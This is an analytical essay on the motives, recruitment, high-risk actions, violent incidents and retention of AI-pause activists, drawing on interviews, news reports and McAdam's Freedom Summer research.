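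Rehman has put her degree and her ambition to become a professor on hold. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She told the magazine that thinking about AI often makes her cry: "I love everyone and I don't want the world to end." She was afraid of losing people long before she was afraid of AI, so the argument about extinction may have focused an old fear on AI and made it more urgent.

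Some activists express a much calmer fear of extinction. Callum Burns-Curd, the computational intelligence graduate at the London march of February 2026, told Transformer that his main concern was being turned into a paperclip. He was referring to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips uses up everything else to make them. Burns-Curd doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but the speed of progress had alarmed him.

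Duty is harder to document because activists talk more about other people's duties than their own. Staff of PauseAI US say it is morally wrong to work for an AI company. Almost everyone already obeys that rule, so believing in it can't explain why someone with an unrelated job would spend weekends campaigning. That person would need to believe in a much more demanding duty to help stop AI.

Elmore comes closest to saying that she acts from duty, since she feels obliged to protect sentient creatures. She has also told effective altruists that she is very concerned about AI systems becoming sentient, and she thinks a pause is the only safe next step for them too. This is an unusually pure case of duty because she would gain nothing from protecting these systems.

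PauseAI's leaders seem to be counting on self-interest more than duty to make the movement grow. Da Rui and Fournes suspect that much of the public sees a pause as an abstract cause taken up on behalf of future generations. They expect the movement to spread faster once people see that a pause also protects their own immediate interests, because people defending their own interests have generally built more successful movements than allies acting on behalf of others.

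### The most useful thing one can do

David Gould, the maths teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia, gives reasons that are mostly about where his effort would make a difference. He accepts that 50 people close to politicians would achieve far more than "a maths teacher with no connections". But as far as he could tell, no such people were talking to Australian politicians about extinction, so he decided doing it himself was better than nothing.

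Gould then compared this with his other options. He says he has no technical skills and no capital, which rules out safety research and large donations. He concluded that campaigning is probably "more impactful than anything else that I can do". Australia is not a major player in AI, but it has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, so he thinks it could help push both towards a treaty. When he started, his gut feeling was that a treaty had about a 15% chance. Recent events have raised his estimate, but he says it is still nowhere near 50%.

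In earlier comments on LessWrong, Gould called himself a complete layperson who was unsure what to think, because very clever people disagreed about whether the risk was large or close to zero. He also pointed out that climate scientists had agreed on their problem within about 15 years, and that AI had no equivalent of the UN's climate panel. His story is quite different from Rehman's. Gould describes being persuaded slowly and then working out what he could do, and says little about being afraid.

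People with far more options have also decided to campaign. A full-time PauseAI volunteer who had quit a job in AI research and development said they chose campaigning over other safety work because too few people were doing it and it could help in several independent ways. Fournes, who could have kept working in deep learning, chose PauseAI for similar reasons.

### Relief, company and anger

On its page about Australia, PauseAI acknowledges that catastrophes are hard to think about and that many people see no point in worrying because they assume they can do nothing. It responds that "it's better to act than to simply worry." This seems to be true for some activists, such as the software developer who found hope and companionship in PauseAI.

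PauseAI UK holds social events throughout the year and says the sense of community keeps people active for months and years. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer describes the February 2026 march in London and the hot vegan food and discussion that followed. She saw eating and talking together as a small way of living in the kind of world she wanted. But taking part may only partly relieve people's distress, which can also drive them to leave. Rehman has done a great deal for the campaign and still cries several times a week.

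Anger was easier to find in London. One of the three picture-book authors and illustrators, who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", told Transformer that AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". When Pull The Plug invited people to its December march, it listed copyright theft, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage, but did not mention extinction. It said women, trans people and racial minorities suffer more of the harm.

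Some of this anger is more about power than about AI. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke at the February march mostly about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Mills reports that protesters at the December march walked behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. People who fear extinction can also be angry about corporate power, since a handful of companies are taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

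### Why not leave it to other people?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why anyone works for a benefit that everyone will share. An AI treaty would protect people whether or not they campaigned for it, so someone who only wants to be safe would do best to let others do the work. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns and there is no treaty. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

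A made-up example shows how severe it is. Suppose 50,000 campaigners around the world each give 200 hours a year, and together they raise the chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that a treaty would lower everyone's chance of being killed by AI by 10 percentage points. If all the campaigners contribute equally, one of them adds:

5% ÷ 50,000 = 0.0001%, or one in a million, to the chance of a treaty

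one in a million × 10% = one in ten million, to her own chance of surviving

This is roughly the risk of dying on a 50-mile car journey in Britain, so driving to a few meetings could cancel the whole benefit.

More fear hardly helps. Even if she were certain to die without a treaty and certain to live with one, her 200 hours would improve her chances by only one in a million. What matters much more is whose lives she counts:

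| Whose survival she counts | Number of people | Expected lives saved by her 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Her family and close friends | 20 | 0.000002 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 800 |

Someone who cares about everyone, as Rehman says she does, would expect to save four lives for each hour of campaigning. Expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, gives a very strong answer to the free-rider problem, as long as the person cares about strangers.

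Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. The 5 points could be 0.05, in which case the answer falls from 800 lives to eight. They could also be negative if the movement makes politicians less willing to act, and then she would do more good by not campaigning. Gould's 15% doesn't help, because it is his estimate of the chance that a treaty happens at all, not of how much he changes that chance. Even if the figure of 800 were correct, she might save more people by doing something else.

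The calculation also depends on how many others are already campaigning. Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany told the Walsroder Zeitung that he had first thought about superintelligence ten or twelve years earlier, as a computer science student. He assumed that it was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and, like a free rider, that other people would deal with it if someone did.

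He changed his mind because ChatGPT and AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, made superintelligence seem close, and because surprisingly few people seemed interested in where this was leading. The first few campaigners in a country can plausibly make more difference than the ten-thousandth, so finding that nobody else is working on a problem is a good reason to start. That reason gets weaker as the movement grows. A newcomer who hears that tens of thousands of people have just signed up could reasonably decide that enough others are already working on it.

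People who act from duty don't need to calculate whether they will make a difference. Many people vote although one vote almost never decides an election, because they think everyone should do their share. Someone who feels this way about AI has a reason to campaign even if her own contribution changes nothing. But a sense of duty doesn't settle how large her share is. She might feel she had done it after one email to a politician, and she also has duties to her children and her employer. Duty therefore better explains why someone does anything at all than why Schmidt gave up a doctorate.

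Olson's solution was "selective incentives", benefits that only participants receive. For example, a trade union might offer its members cheap insurance. The London march had a small incentive of this kind. Evans reports that a speaker at the opening rally promised everyone a free hot meal.

Friendship is similar, because people have to attend a meeting to make friends there. Relief from helplessness and the satisfaction of carrying a flag that took six hours to make are also private benefits. Activists get all these benefits whether or not there is ever a treaty.

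But people can also make friends in a choir or a climbing club, where they don't have to think about extinction. Fellowship couldn't have been much of an incentive for the first British campaigners either, since only two came to the first protest in 2023. It also rewards people for turning up, whether or not they are useful, so someone could enjoy every social event for a year and never contact a politician.

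The most plausible account combines these answers. People like Gould and Schmidt can start a group almost alone because they think the work matters and nobody else is doing it. The group can then attract people who would never have started one. If this is right, the average member's reasons should become more social as a group grows, but nobody has checked whether they do.

### What the London marchers wanted

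The march of 28 February 2026, which drew around 300 people, is the best event for comparing motives because several people with different views wrote about it. Transformer's reporter found that the environment was one of the most prominent concerns, and many people mentioned data centres and water. Artists feared for their work. Several people thought AI was mostly good for frivolous things such as memes, and worried that using it would make people worse at thinking. A musician suggested licensing legitimate uses instead of banning AI.

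The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer, who came as a mother and a creative worker as well as an activist, kept hearing about nature, livelihoods and a loss of control. She used "loss of control" to mean that AI was appearing in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked whether people wanted it. AI safety researchers use the same phrase for a system that humans can no longer stop. A questionnaire that offered "loss of control" as a reason for marching would therefore not distinguish between these two fears.

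Another marcher, at their first protest, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, but is otherwise optimistic about AI. They liked walking with people who felt the same way about extinction. But they thought most of the speeches were generic complaints about big technology companies. They did not want to support those complaints, and they joined only some of the chants. Someone else tried to start a chant about extinction and later said its modest success was the only reason the day had been worth it.

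All three accounts mostly describe the concerns the writer would have been listening for. The volunteer also wrote that "thousands" marched, so her impressions of the crowd should be treated with some caution. The most useful detail comes from the assembly afterwards, where the first-time protester sat at a table of six. Three people there were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true share mainly worried about extinction could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths.

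The organisers attracted different kinds of people, so the mix of marchers depends on how many came with each group. PauseAI UK claimed an even split, but one marcher doubted this and guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many. PauseAI UK's claim seems more likely, because if only a quarter of the marchers had come with it, at most a third of the people who registered with it would have turned up, a far lower share than at its protest the previous summer.

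These accounts are also relevant to a disagreement about the marchers. Da Rui and Fournes say the marchers changed their minds at the assembly and came to support a pause, but a participant denies this.

The timing supports the participant's account. Before the assembly began, Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that "we've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." PauseAI said in its press release that day that people had marched to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer also says the marchers were asking for a pause. At the assembly, one table reported that the only thing everyone could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

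Most marchers had therefore probably accepted the demand before they sat down, or at least didn't mind marching behind it. But they did not all mean the same thing by it. PauseAI wants AI development to stop until experts know how to make it safe. The volunteer wanted a pause long enough "for people to decide together what we are building". A citizens' assembly vote to continue might satisfy her, but PauseAI would keep protesting.

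### How common is the fear of extinction?

Gould estimates that about half of PauseAI Australia's newcomers care much less about extinction than about other things. This is the only figure anyone has given for the motives of people who join a pause group. Gould fears extinction himself and tries to keep the group focused on it, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many newcomers care more about other things.

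It is still a rough guess about what he calls a "very, very small group". If he had 20 people in mind, and they were typical of everyone who joins such groups, the true share could be from about 30% to 70%. The other half also don't necessarily care mostly about extinction, since some may worry equally about several things.

Other organisers' accounts are consistent with a mixed membership. PauseAI UK expects many people to care more about losing jobs to automation or about autonomous killer robots than about extinction, because these are easier to imagine. It presents all these risks on a single scale that runs up to extinction, and hopes that people will move along it. Transformer also reports, citing research by Social Change Lab, that no other issue is as likely as autonomous weapons to make people regard AI as threatening.

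Elmore welcomes people with different reasons for wanting a pause and doesn't ask them to change those reasons. When someone who doubted both extinction and superintelligence asked her how PauseAI US would appeal to people like them, she described a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason. Its members included artists, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and diplomats concerned mainly about inequality between rich and poor countries. She said that she and most leaders of the PauseAI groups fear extinction most.

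Elmore argues that a pause would help with all these problems, so her members don't need to agree on which is worst. This is true of harms that would come from stronger models, but less true of those that existing models already cause. An illustrator whose publisher has started using AI for covers would get little from a pause on frontier AI, because the system that replaced her would stay legal.

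If Elmore's description of the leaders is right and Gould's estimate is close, organisers are considerably more worried about extinction than the people they recruit. This would make sense, because someone who thinks everyone might die has a stronger reason to give up evenings or a career than someone annoyed by AI-generated pictures. Interviews with leaders would then overstate how worried the movement as a whole is about extinction.

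Gould's estimate dates from before September 2026, and the balance may have shifted since. People signed up to PauseAI UK that month after researchers warned of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told Foot that the message had suddenly clicked, and that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause. Many of the newcomers presumably came because of those warnings, but AI agents were also hacking companies at the time, which could easily have led someone to sign up.

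### Why experts signed the pause letter in 2023

The only published interviews that ask why people publicly supported a pause are with signatories of the March 2023 open letter. The interviews appear in *Why They're Worried*, which Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote that spring for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 early signatories, including almost everyone from MIT, because they were sure their emails would reach people there. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and spoke to 21 people.

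The signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause believed that AI development was moving too fast. Almost none had much hope that companies would really pause, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another signatory hadn't read all of it.

People mostly signed the letter because they hoped it would influence someone. Some thought it would give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak. Others wanted to alert the public or get regulators to act. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, worried about the usual practice of releasing software and fixing problems as they appear. He thought that in some possible futures there might be "only one shot at getting something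 right" with AI.

These findings describe experts' views when GPT-4 was new, and some signatories may have changed their minds. They also can't be generalized to activists. The Future of Life Institute had personally asked hundreds of prominent people to sign, which took only a few minutes. The free-rider problem hardly arises for famous people, whose names might attract real attention with so little effort, but it does for an unknown volunteer who gives up 200 hours and is likely to attract much less.

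The interviews are still a useful warning against inferring people's beliefs from the demand they support. A professor signed a letter while disagreeing with almost every line, and a marcher could carry a placard that someone handed out at the start without agreeing with it. Similarly, Gould campaigns for a treaty that he thinks probably won't happen.

### Why stated reasons may not be the cause

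People can be honest about their reasons for joining and still be wrong about them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Joining a campaign is a much bigger decision, and people surely think about it more, but they may still overlook the role of luck and circumstance, such as a free weekend or a friendly reply on a chat server.

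A reason can also be real without explaining why one person acts and another doesn't. Everyone who applied to join the Freedom Summer civil rights campaign already believed in it. According to da Rui and Fournes's summary of McAdam's results, those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, rather than in how strongly they believed. Volunteers asked why they went would presumably have talked about racial injustice, but the applicants who withdrew could truthfully have said they cared about it too.

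People also adjust their reasons to the listener. During the London march, a passing lawyer asked the Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer what her biggest fears about AI were. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but these seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the middle of a march. She started instead with data centres' use of energy and water, which a researcher would have recorded as an environmental concern.

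Campaign groups deliberately make similar choices. PauseAI's jobs campaign uses worries about employment to start conversations about extinction, so an organiser who is terrified of extinction may spend an afternoon talking about redundancies. By contrast, PauseAI Australia's volunteers always bring conversations with politicians back to extinction, and presumably some of these volunteers are among the half who care much less about it. Gould's account appeared on LessWrong, where readers respect careful reasoning about impact and might be less impressed by someone who just wanted to meet people.

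People's reasons can also change after they join. Someone who went to a first meeting because a friend was going might read a lot about AI over the next year and then sincerely say that they campaign to prevent extinction, which would explain why they stay but not why they came. To tell the two apart, PauseAI would have to ask people for their reasons when they sign up and again a year later.

A study of why people march would also have to question people who didn't come. At least a third of the people who registered with PauseAI for the February march probably stayed away. If they were just as afraid of extinction as the marchers, fear might explain why all of them registered, but not why only some turned up.

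## Who leaves a job, risks arrest or goes without food

Many people fear extinction from AI, but very few have given up a career, gone to jail or stopped eating because of it. Sociologists call such action high-cost or high-risk activism. Cost is the time, money and energy an action takes, and risk is the danger it brings, such as injury, arrest or a ruined reputation. Organising lawful rallies full-time without pay has a high cost but little risk, while a sit-in can take only an hour but lead to a criminal record.

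### The volunteers who went to Mississippi

The best evidence on who takes such steps comes from Freedom Summer. In 1964 about a thousand volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, went to Mississippi to support the civil rights movement, according to Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer. Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a review of McAdam's later book. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers just as the project was starting.

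McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) uses the original application forms to compare 720 people who took part with the 241, about a quarter of the total, who applied and then withdrew. Most studies of activists look only at people who acted. McAdam could also read what those who withdrew had written before either group knew how the summer would go.

The two groups differed little in conviction. Those who went had done more civil rights work, belonged to more organisations, and had more and closer ties to other participants. McAdam could trace these ties because the application form asked applicants to name people who should hear about their summer, and some named other applicants.

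McAdam argues that people work up to dangerous activism. Someone goes to a safe event, makes friends there, starts to think of themselves as an activist and then agrees to something harder. By that stage, pulling out would mean letting friends down.

Conviction may still matter despite these results. Everyone McAdam studied had volunteered to spend a summer in Mississippi, so nearly all of them believed in the cause. Similarly, height barely predicts who scores most on a professional basketball team, because all the players are tall, but it strongly affects who makes the team.

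McAdam also wrote about biographical availability, meaning how free a person's circumstances leave them to protest. He listed full-time work, marriage and family responsibilities as constraints. The blog post *Biographical Availability* adds sick, ageing parents and jobs with long hours, and calls social movements "mostly hopeless" at coping with such constraints. Freedom Summer is a poor test of the idea because most applicants were students, who tend to have few such constraints.

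### Leaving work

Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a software company on hold in 2023 to start PauseAI. He had first become worried about AI after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Friendships within the movement can't explain his decision, because the movement hardly existed yet.

His work may explain more, since someone who runs a company can sometimes step back and return later, which an ordinary employee usually can't. The developer who quit his job after PauseCon Brussels probably took a bigger career risk, but he had already met other activists, as McAdam's theory would predict.

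Full-time volunteers also need a way to support themselves. Fournes worked in quantitative finance, which generally pays well, before his two unpaid years at PauseAI. He may have had savings, although that is a guess. Savings, a partner's salary or cheap housing could easily determine which of two equally worried people can afford to volunteer full-time. A study of these volunteers should therefore cover their finances as well as their beliefs.

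### The hunger strikes and the blockade

Three men went on hunger strike over AI in September 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Guido Reichstadter began on September 1 outside Anthropic's headquarters and lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. He says in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Michaël Trazzi started fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began.

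In Stop AI's best-known blockade, on 22 February that year, members chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* notes that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and so chose to accept arrest. The three people charged, Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, said they wanted a trial to publicise their cause.

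More is public about these three than about almost any other pause activist. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) adds some detail on Reichstadter's working life. The table gives ages in late 2025, and a dash marks a detail missing from the reports.

| Person | Age | Work | Family | Earlier activism | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | 45 | Former owner of a jewellery business | Two teenage children | Climate, abortion rights, PauseAI | Morgan; Zhou; KQED |
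| Michaël Trazzi | – | Filmmaker and former AI researcher | – | – | Morgan |
| Sam Kirchner | 27 | Former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student | Has a sister | PauseAI | Morgan; KQED |
| Wynd Kaufmyn | 68 | Retired computer science teacher | Divorced | Labour organising, protest in support of Palestine | Morgan; KQED; Gazetteer SF |

Reichstadter's earlier activism stands out most. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change, so he knew he could go that long without food before he sat down outside Anthropic. In June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

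Kaufmyn's path is close to the one McAdam described, since her earlier activism led her to the people who drew her into the blockades. She moved to the Bay Area for graduate study, attracted partly by Berkeley's radical politics, and settled there. She met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a pro-Palestinian protest, where they told her about Stop AI, and she began going to its meetings.

She also had unusually few of the constraints that McAdam listed. A conviction can end a teacher's career, but Kaufmyn had already retired after more than 40 years at City College of San Francisco. Retired people in general may be freer to risk arrest. At the Extinction Rebellion protests of April 2019, people over 55 made up a larger share of those charged than of the crowd.

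Before her trial, Kaufmyn said, "I'm willing to accept the consequences." In June 2026 a jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, and the judge dismissed one of them on free speech grounds. She had faced up to a year in jail. She was sentenced to 14 days, seven of which she had to serve, plus fines she could work off through 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

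Democracy Now! reports that she is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. That is true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had already been in San Francisco County Jail in December 2025, after police arrested him for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

Trazzi's ties to other activists are harder to judge. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he says he is there "in support of Guido Reichstadter" and "because we are in an emergency". Reichstadter clearly inspired him, but McAdam measured ties between people who knew each other, and Trazzi could have only read about Reichstadter.

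Stop AI's few members had much closer ties, since most of them once shared a house in West Oakland. Living together probably made it harder to skip a blockade that their housemates were planning. But people who move across the country to join a protest group are already very committed, so sharing a house may have been as much a result of their commitment as a cause of it.

Reichstadter had far less biographical availability than Kaufmyn. He left a 20-year career and two teenage children behind in Florida. (Zhou dates the move to 2022, but Morgan's date of 2024 fits better with Reichstadter having met Kirchner through PauseAI, which began in 2023.) Sociologists usually count children as something that keeps people at home, and that is probably true for most parents, but Reichstadter told KQED that he was away from his children because he wanted to guarantee them a future.

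His case also shows that people can make themselves available for activism. He had given up his earlier life to campaign, but a researcher who met him in 2025 might have recorded a man with no regular job who lived far from his family, and concluded that this freedom had made him an activist.

### Do they simply believe it more?

Kaufmyn told a press conference that she and the other defendants saw a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked people to imagine what they would do if they believed that. She gave Morgan a different reason for taking part, saying that corporations run the world and that for her the campaign was about "being anti-fascist".

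Her first explanation is plausible. Someone who expects extinction in 30 years has little reason to go to jail now. Beliefs also vary more among pause activists than they did among the Freedom Summer applicants, because some marchers care mainly about jobs or art. Conviction could therefore matter more in this movement than it did in McAdam's study.

But believing that AI could cause extinction can't be enough to make someone go without food, since Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about extinction for over twenty years and has not gone on hunger strike. When this came up in the interview *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, Reichstadter answered, "People can find many different reasons not to do things."

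Someone as sure as Reichstadter that AI will kill everyone could reasonably decide against a hunger strike because they think meeting with a senator is more likely to prevent it. Reichstadter thinks sacrifice can change public opinion, and he cites the Birmingham civil rights campaign of 1963. He says that police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren there and that this led directly to the Civil Rights Act. Reichstadter had demanded that Anthropic's chief executive meet him, and after 30 days he had received no response.

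PauseAI forbids illegal protest, so a member who wants to block a door has to do it outside the group, as Kirchner and Reichstadter did. The lack of arrests at PauseAI's events is therefore not evidence that its members are less frightened or less brave than Stop AI's.

McAdam's method would work for AI protests too. Wilkins reports that more than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office building in August 2026 and that police arrested 13 of them. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the action, so it was not strictly a pause protest. One of the organisers said her friends "chose to risk arrest", which suggests at least some had decided beforehand. A researcher could ask the students who were arrested and those who were not about their friends in the group, past protests, jobs and beliefs.

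Nobody has published a similar comparison for Stop AI or the hunger strikers. The cases above fit McAdam's findings fairly well, especially on earlier activism. But many people with long histories of protest and friends in the movement have presumably never risked arrest or gone on hunger strike, and the press has no reason to profile them.

### Two cases involving violence

In November 2025 Stop AI reported that a senior member, Kirchner, had made statements "renouncing nonviolence" and had assaulted a colleague. According to City Journal, the group said the colleague had refused to let him buy a weapon with group funds. Stop AI feared he might use a weapon against AI company employees, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

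According to Morgan, Kirchner hit the colleague, Matthew Hall, several times in the head and later apologised. Friends said Kirchner had been under great stress and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest, but only for missing a court hearing in the case over the OpenAI protests. In June 2026 Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared.

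Stop AI expelled Kirchner, denounced what he had done and warned the police and AI companies. PauseAI US said that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both statements can be true if the protest came before he started Stop AI.

The other case is the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and no verdict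 appears to have been reported.

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's open Discord server in two years. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said that none of his messages had explicitly called for violence. Stop AI also condemned the attack. It told Goldman and others in a public statement that Moreno-Gama had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there.

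These two cases can't show what kind of person joins the movement, because people know about them only because of the alleged violence. The two men also had very different ties to it. Kirchner co-founded a group and went to its meetings, whereas Moreno-Gama took part only in open forums. More than 1,500 people have been on PauseAI's server alone, and readers can infer almost nothing about the rest from one who is facing trial.

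Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. This could be true even if nearly every activist is harmless, since only one person in a large audience has to react dangerously. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that violent extremists are clearly distinct from people who want regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups.

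Lubrano's distinction is right about what the groups stand for, but it doesn't rule out the effect Weiss-Blatt describes. Testing her claim would require comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who didn't, and accounting for mental illness. The groups may also prevent some violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, says nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Sizemore's claim is just as hard to test, because attacks that people decide against don't make the news.

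## Who stays, who leaves, and burnout

Nobody seems to know what share of pause activists are still active a year after they join. PauseAI could not count the people taking part in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice, its email tool, in 2026. Da Rui and Fournes write that people whom existing organisers bring in and train "tend to stay", but they give no figure. Even a rough retention rate is hard to find for the other groups.

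PauseAI's published totals don't measure how many people stay or leave. When it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2025, PauseAI had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. PauseAI's undated list of achievements includes more than 100 volunteers and more than 2,000 people on its Discord server. A group with 100 volunteers in both January and December may have kept them all or replaced every one, and losses are even easier to miss in a growing group.

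These losses matter because longer stays increase the number of active volunteers as much as extra recruits do. When numbers are steady:

active volunteers = new volunteers per month × average stay in months

About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI in mid-2026. Suppose that a quarter of them, or 50 a month, start work and stay for four months on average. PauseAI would then have 50 × 4 = 200 active volunteers. It could reach 400 by doubling the number of applicants or by persuading people to stay for eight months. The quarter and the four months are invented, but PauseAI has the same two options whatever the true figures are. A group that can't keep up with its newcomers would probably do better to persuade people to stay longer.

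With the same invented figures, if people leave at a steady rate and stay for four months on average, only about 22% of those who started in the September 2026 surge would still be active the following March.

PauseAI may soon be able to measure how many people stay involved instead of guessing. It has run two international campaigns with Activoice, so if it keeps senders' addresses, it could check how many people who sent an email in the first also sent one in the second. It is also setting up a database to log its contacts with people and their responses. Emails would still be a poor measure for the core group, because someone can run a chapter for years without using Activoice.

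It is hard to learn from people who have left. One search for first-person accounts of quitting AI activism found none. That is weak evidence that none exist, but it isn't surprising that they are rare. A volunteer who leaves PauseAI probably misses a few calls, stops reading the chat and never announces it, unlike a researcher who leaves an AI company in protest and can reach millions of people by saying so.

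### When one or two people carry a chapter

The best-documented losses are of entire new chapters, which collapsed when one or two people moved away or got busy. Da Rui and Fournes describe the growth of PauseAI's early chapters as "a bit of a random walk" because small circumstances had large effects.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each organiser has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year. A chapter with one organiser then has a 30% chance of losing its whole leadership. With three organisers who leave independently of each other, the chance is:

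0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 3%

In practice, the risk for the larger chapter would be higher, because organisers are often friends, and a quarrel or a move to another city can make two of them leave at once.

Da Rui and Fournes mention people who were busy or moved, but none who had lost faith in the cause or burned out. The movement might therefore lose more organisers to new jobs or babies than to burnout. But volunteers who have lost faith or burned out may find it easier to say they are busy, and their chapter couldn't tell the difference.

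### The discouraged Australian volunteer

One of the founders of PauseAI Australia nearly became a typical dropout. The volunteer spent six hours on a first email to a politician, then went badly prepared into a first meeting with a staffer. The staffer opened by saying that frontier AI wasn't the politician's department and that they could do nothing about it. The volunteer wondered why the office had accepted the meeting.

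Being told that no constituent had ever raised AI made things worse. The volunteer, who thought their own performance "woeful", left "confused and demoralised".

The volunteer stayed and founded the chapter with three others, but still finds the results of advocacy harder to measure than those of their day job. Anyone who was equally discouraged and quit would have had little reason to comment on a PauseAI fundraising post a year later, so the story can't show how often a bad first meeting drives people away.

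It did show the chapter what to fix. Volunteers now share sample emails that have already worked, so a newcomer who would have spent six hours writing one alone doesn't have to start from scratch. They also compare the replies they get and tell newcomers that contacting a politician at all matters more than perfect wording. Someone experienced can discuss a meeting with the newcomer afterwards or go in their place.

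### Quarrels

Stop AI certainly lost one of its founders, Kirchner, to conflict. The group also removed the other, Reichstadter, in 2025, according to a statement that Goldman quotes. Goldman writes that the group's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared. The group survived, with five people leading it by April 2026, but nobody has reported how many ordinary members left.

Later in 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US. The dispute was mainly over Elmore's posts about people who work for AI companies or socialise with those who do. People discussing *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote PauseAI's statement, which accepted criticism of harmful actions but condemned "attacks on people's character". PauseAI also said it hoped to keep building with people based in the United States, so some American volunteers may now have to choose between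 the two organisations.

A dispute like this can both attract people and put them off. One person in the discussion had disliked PauseAI for perhaps over a year because of things the American group had done, apparently without distinguishing between the two organisations. Another summarised Elmore's case for confrontation, including the claim that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. Both effects could be real, since angry posts probably attract different people from those they put off. To find out which effect is larger, PauseAI US would have to ask newcomers why they joined and leavers why they left.

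Several commenters objected to PauseAI's reasoning for distancing itself from Elmore more than to the decision itself. They thought it absurd that the statement tied criticism of someone's character to a commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI may therefore have disappointed some people who agreed with its decision.

### Fear and the belief that time is short

Many people join the movement out of fear, but it's less clear whether fear also leads people to leave. Laiba Rehman still campaigns, although thinking about AI often makes her cry. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Goldman that some members were anxious in the days after the attack on Sam Altman's home. None of these people is known to have left.

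Longtime volunteers may tell newcomers that taking action eases anxiety, and it probably does for them. But people it doesn't help are less likely to become longtime volunteers.

The belief that little time remains creates a different pressure. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Fournes urged people to drop everything, call in favours and "work overtime", and described himself as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic". He thought the opportunity would last days, not weeks or months, and might never return.

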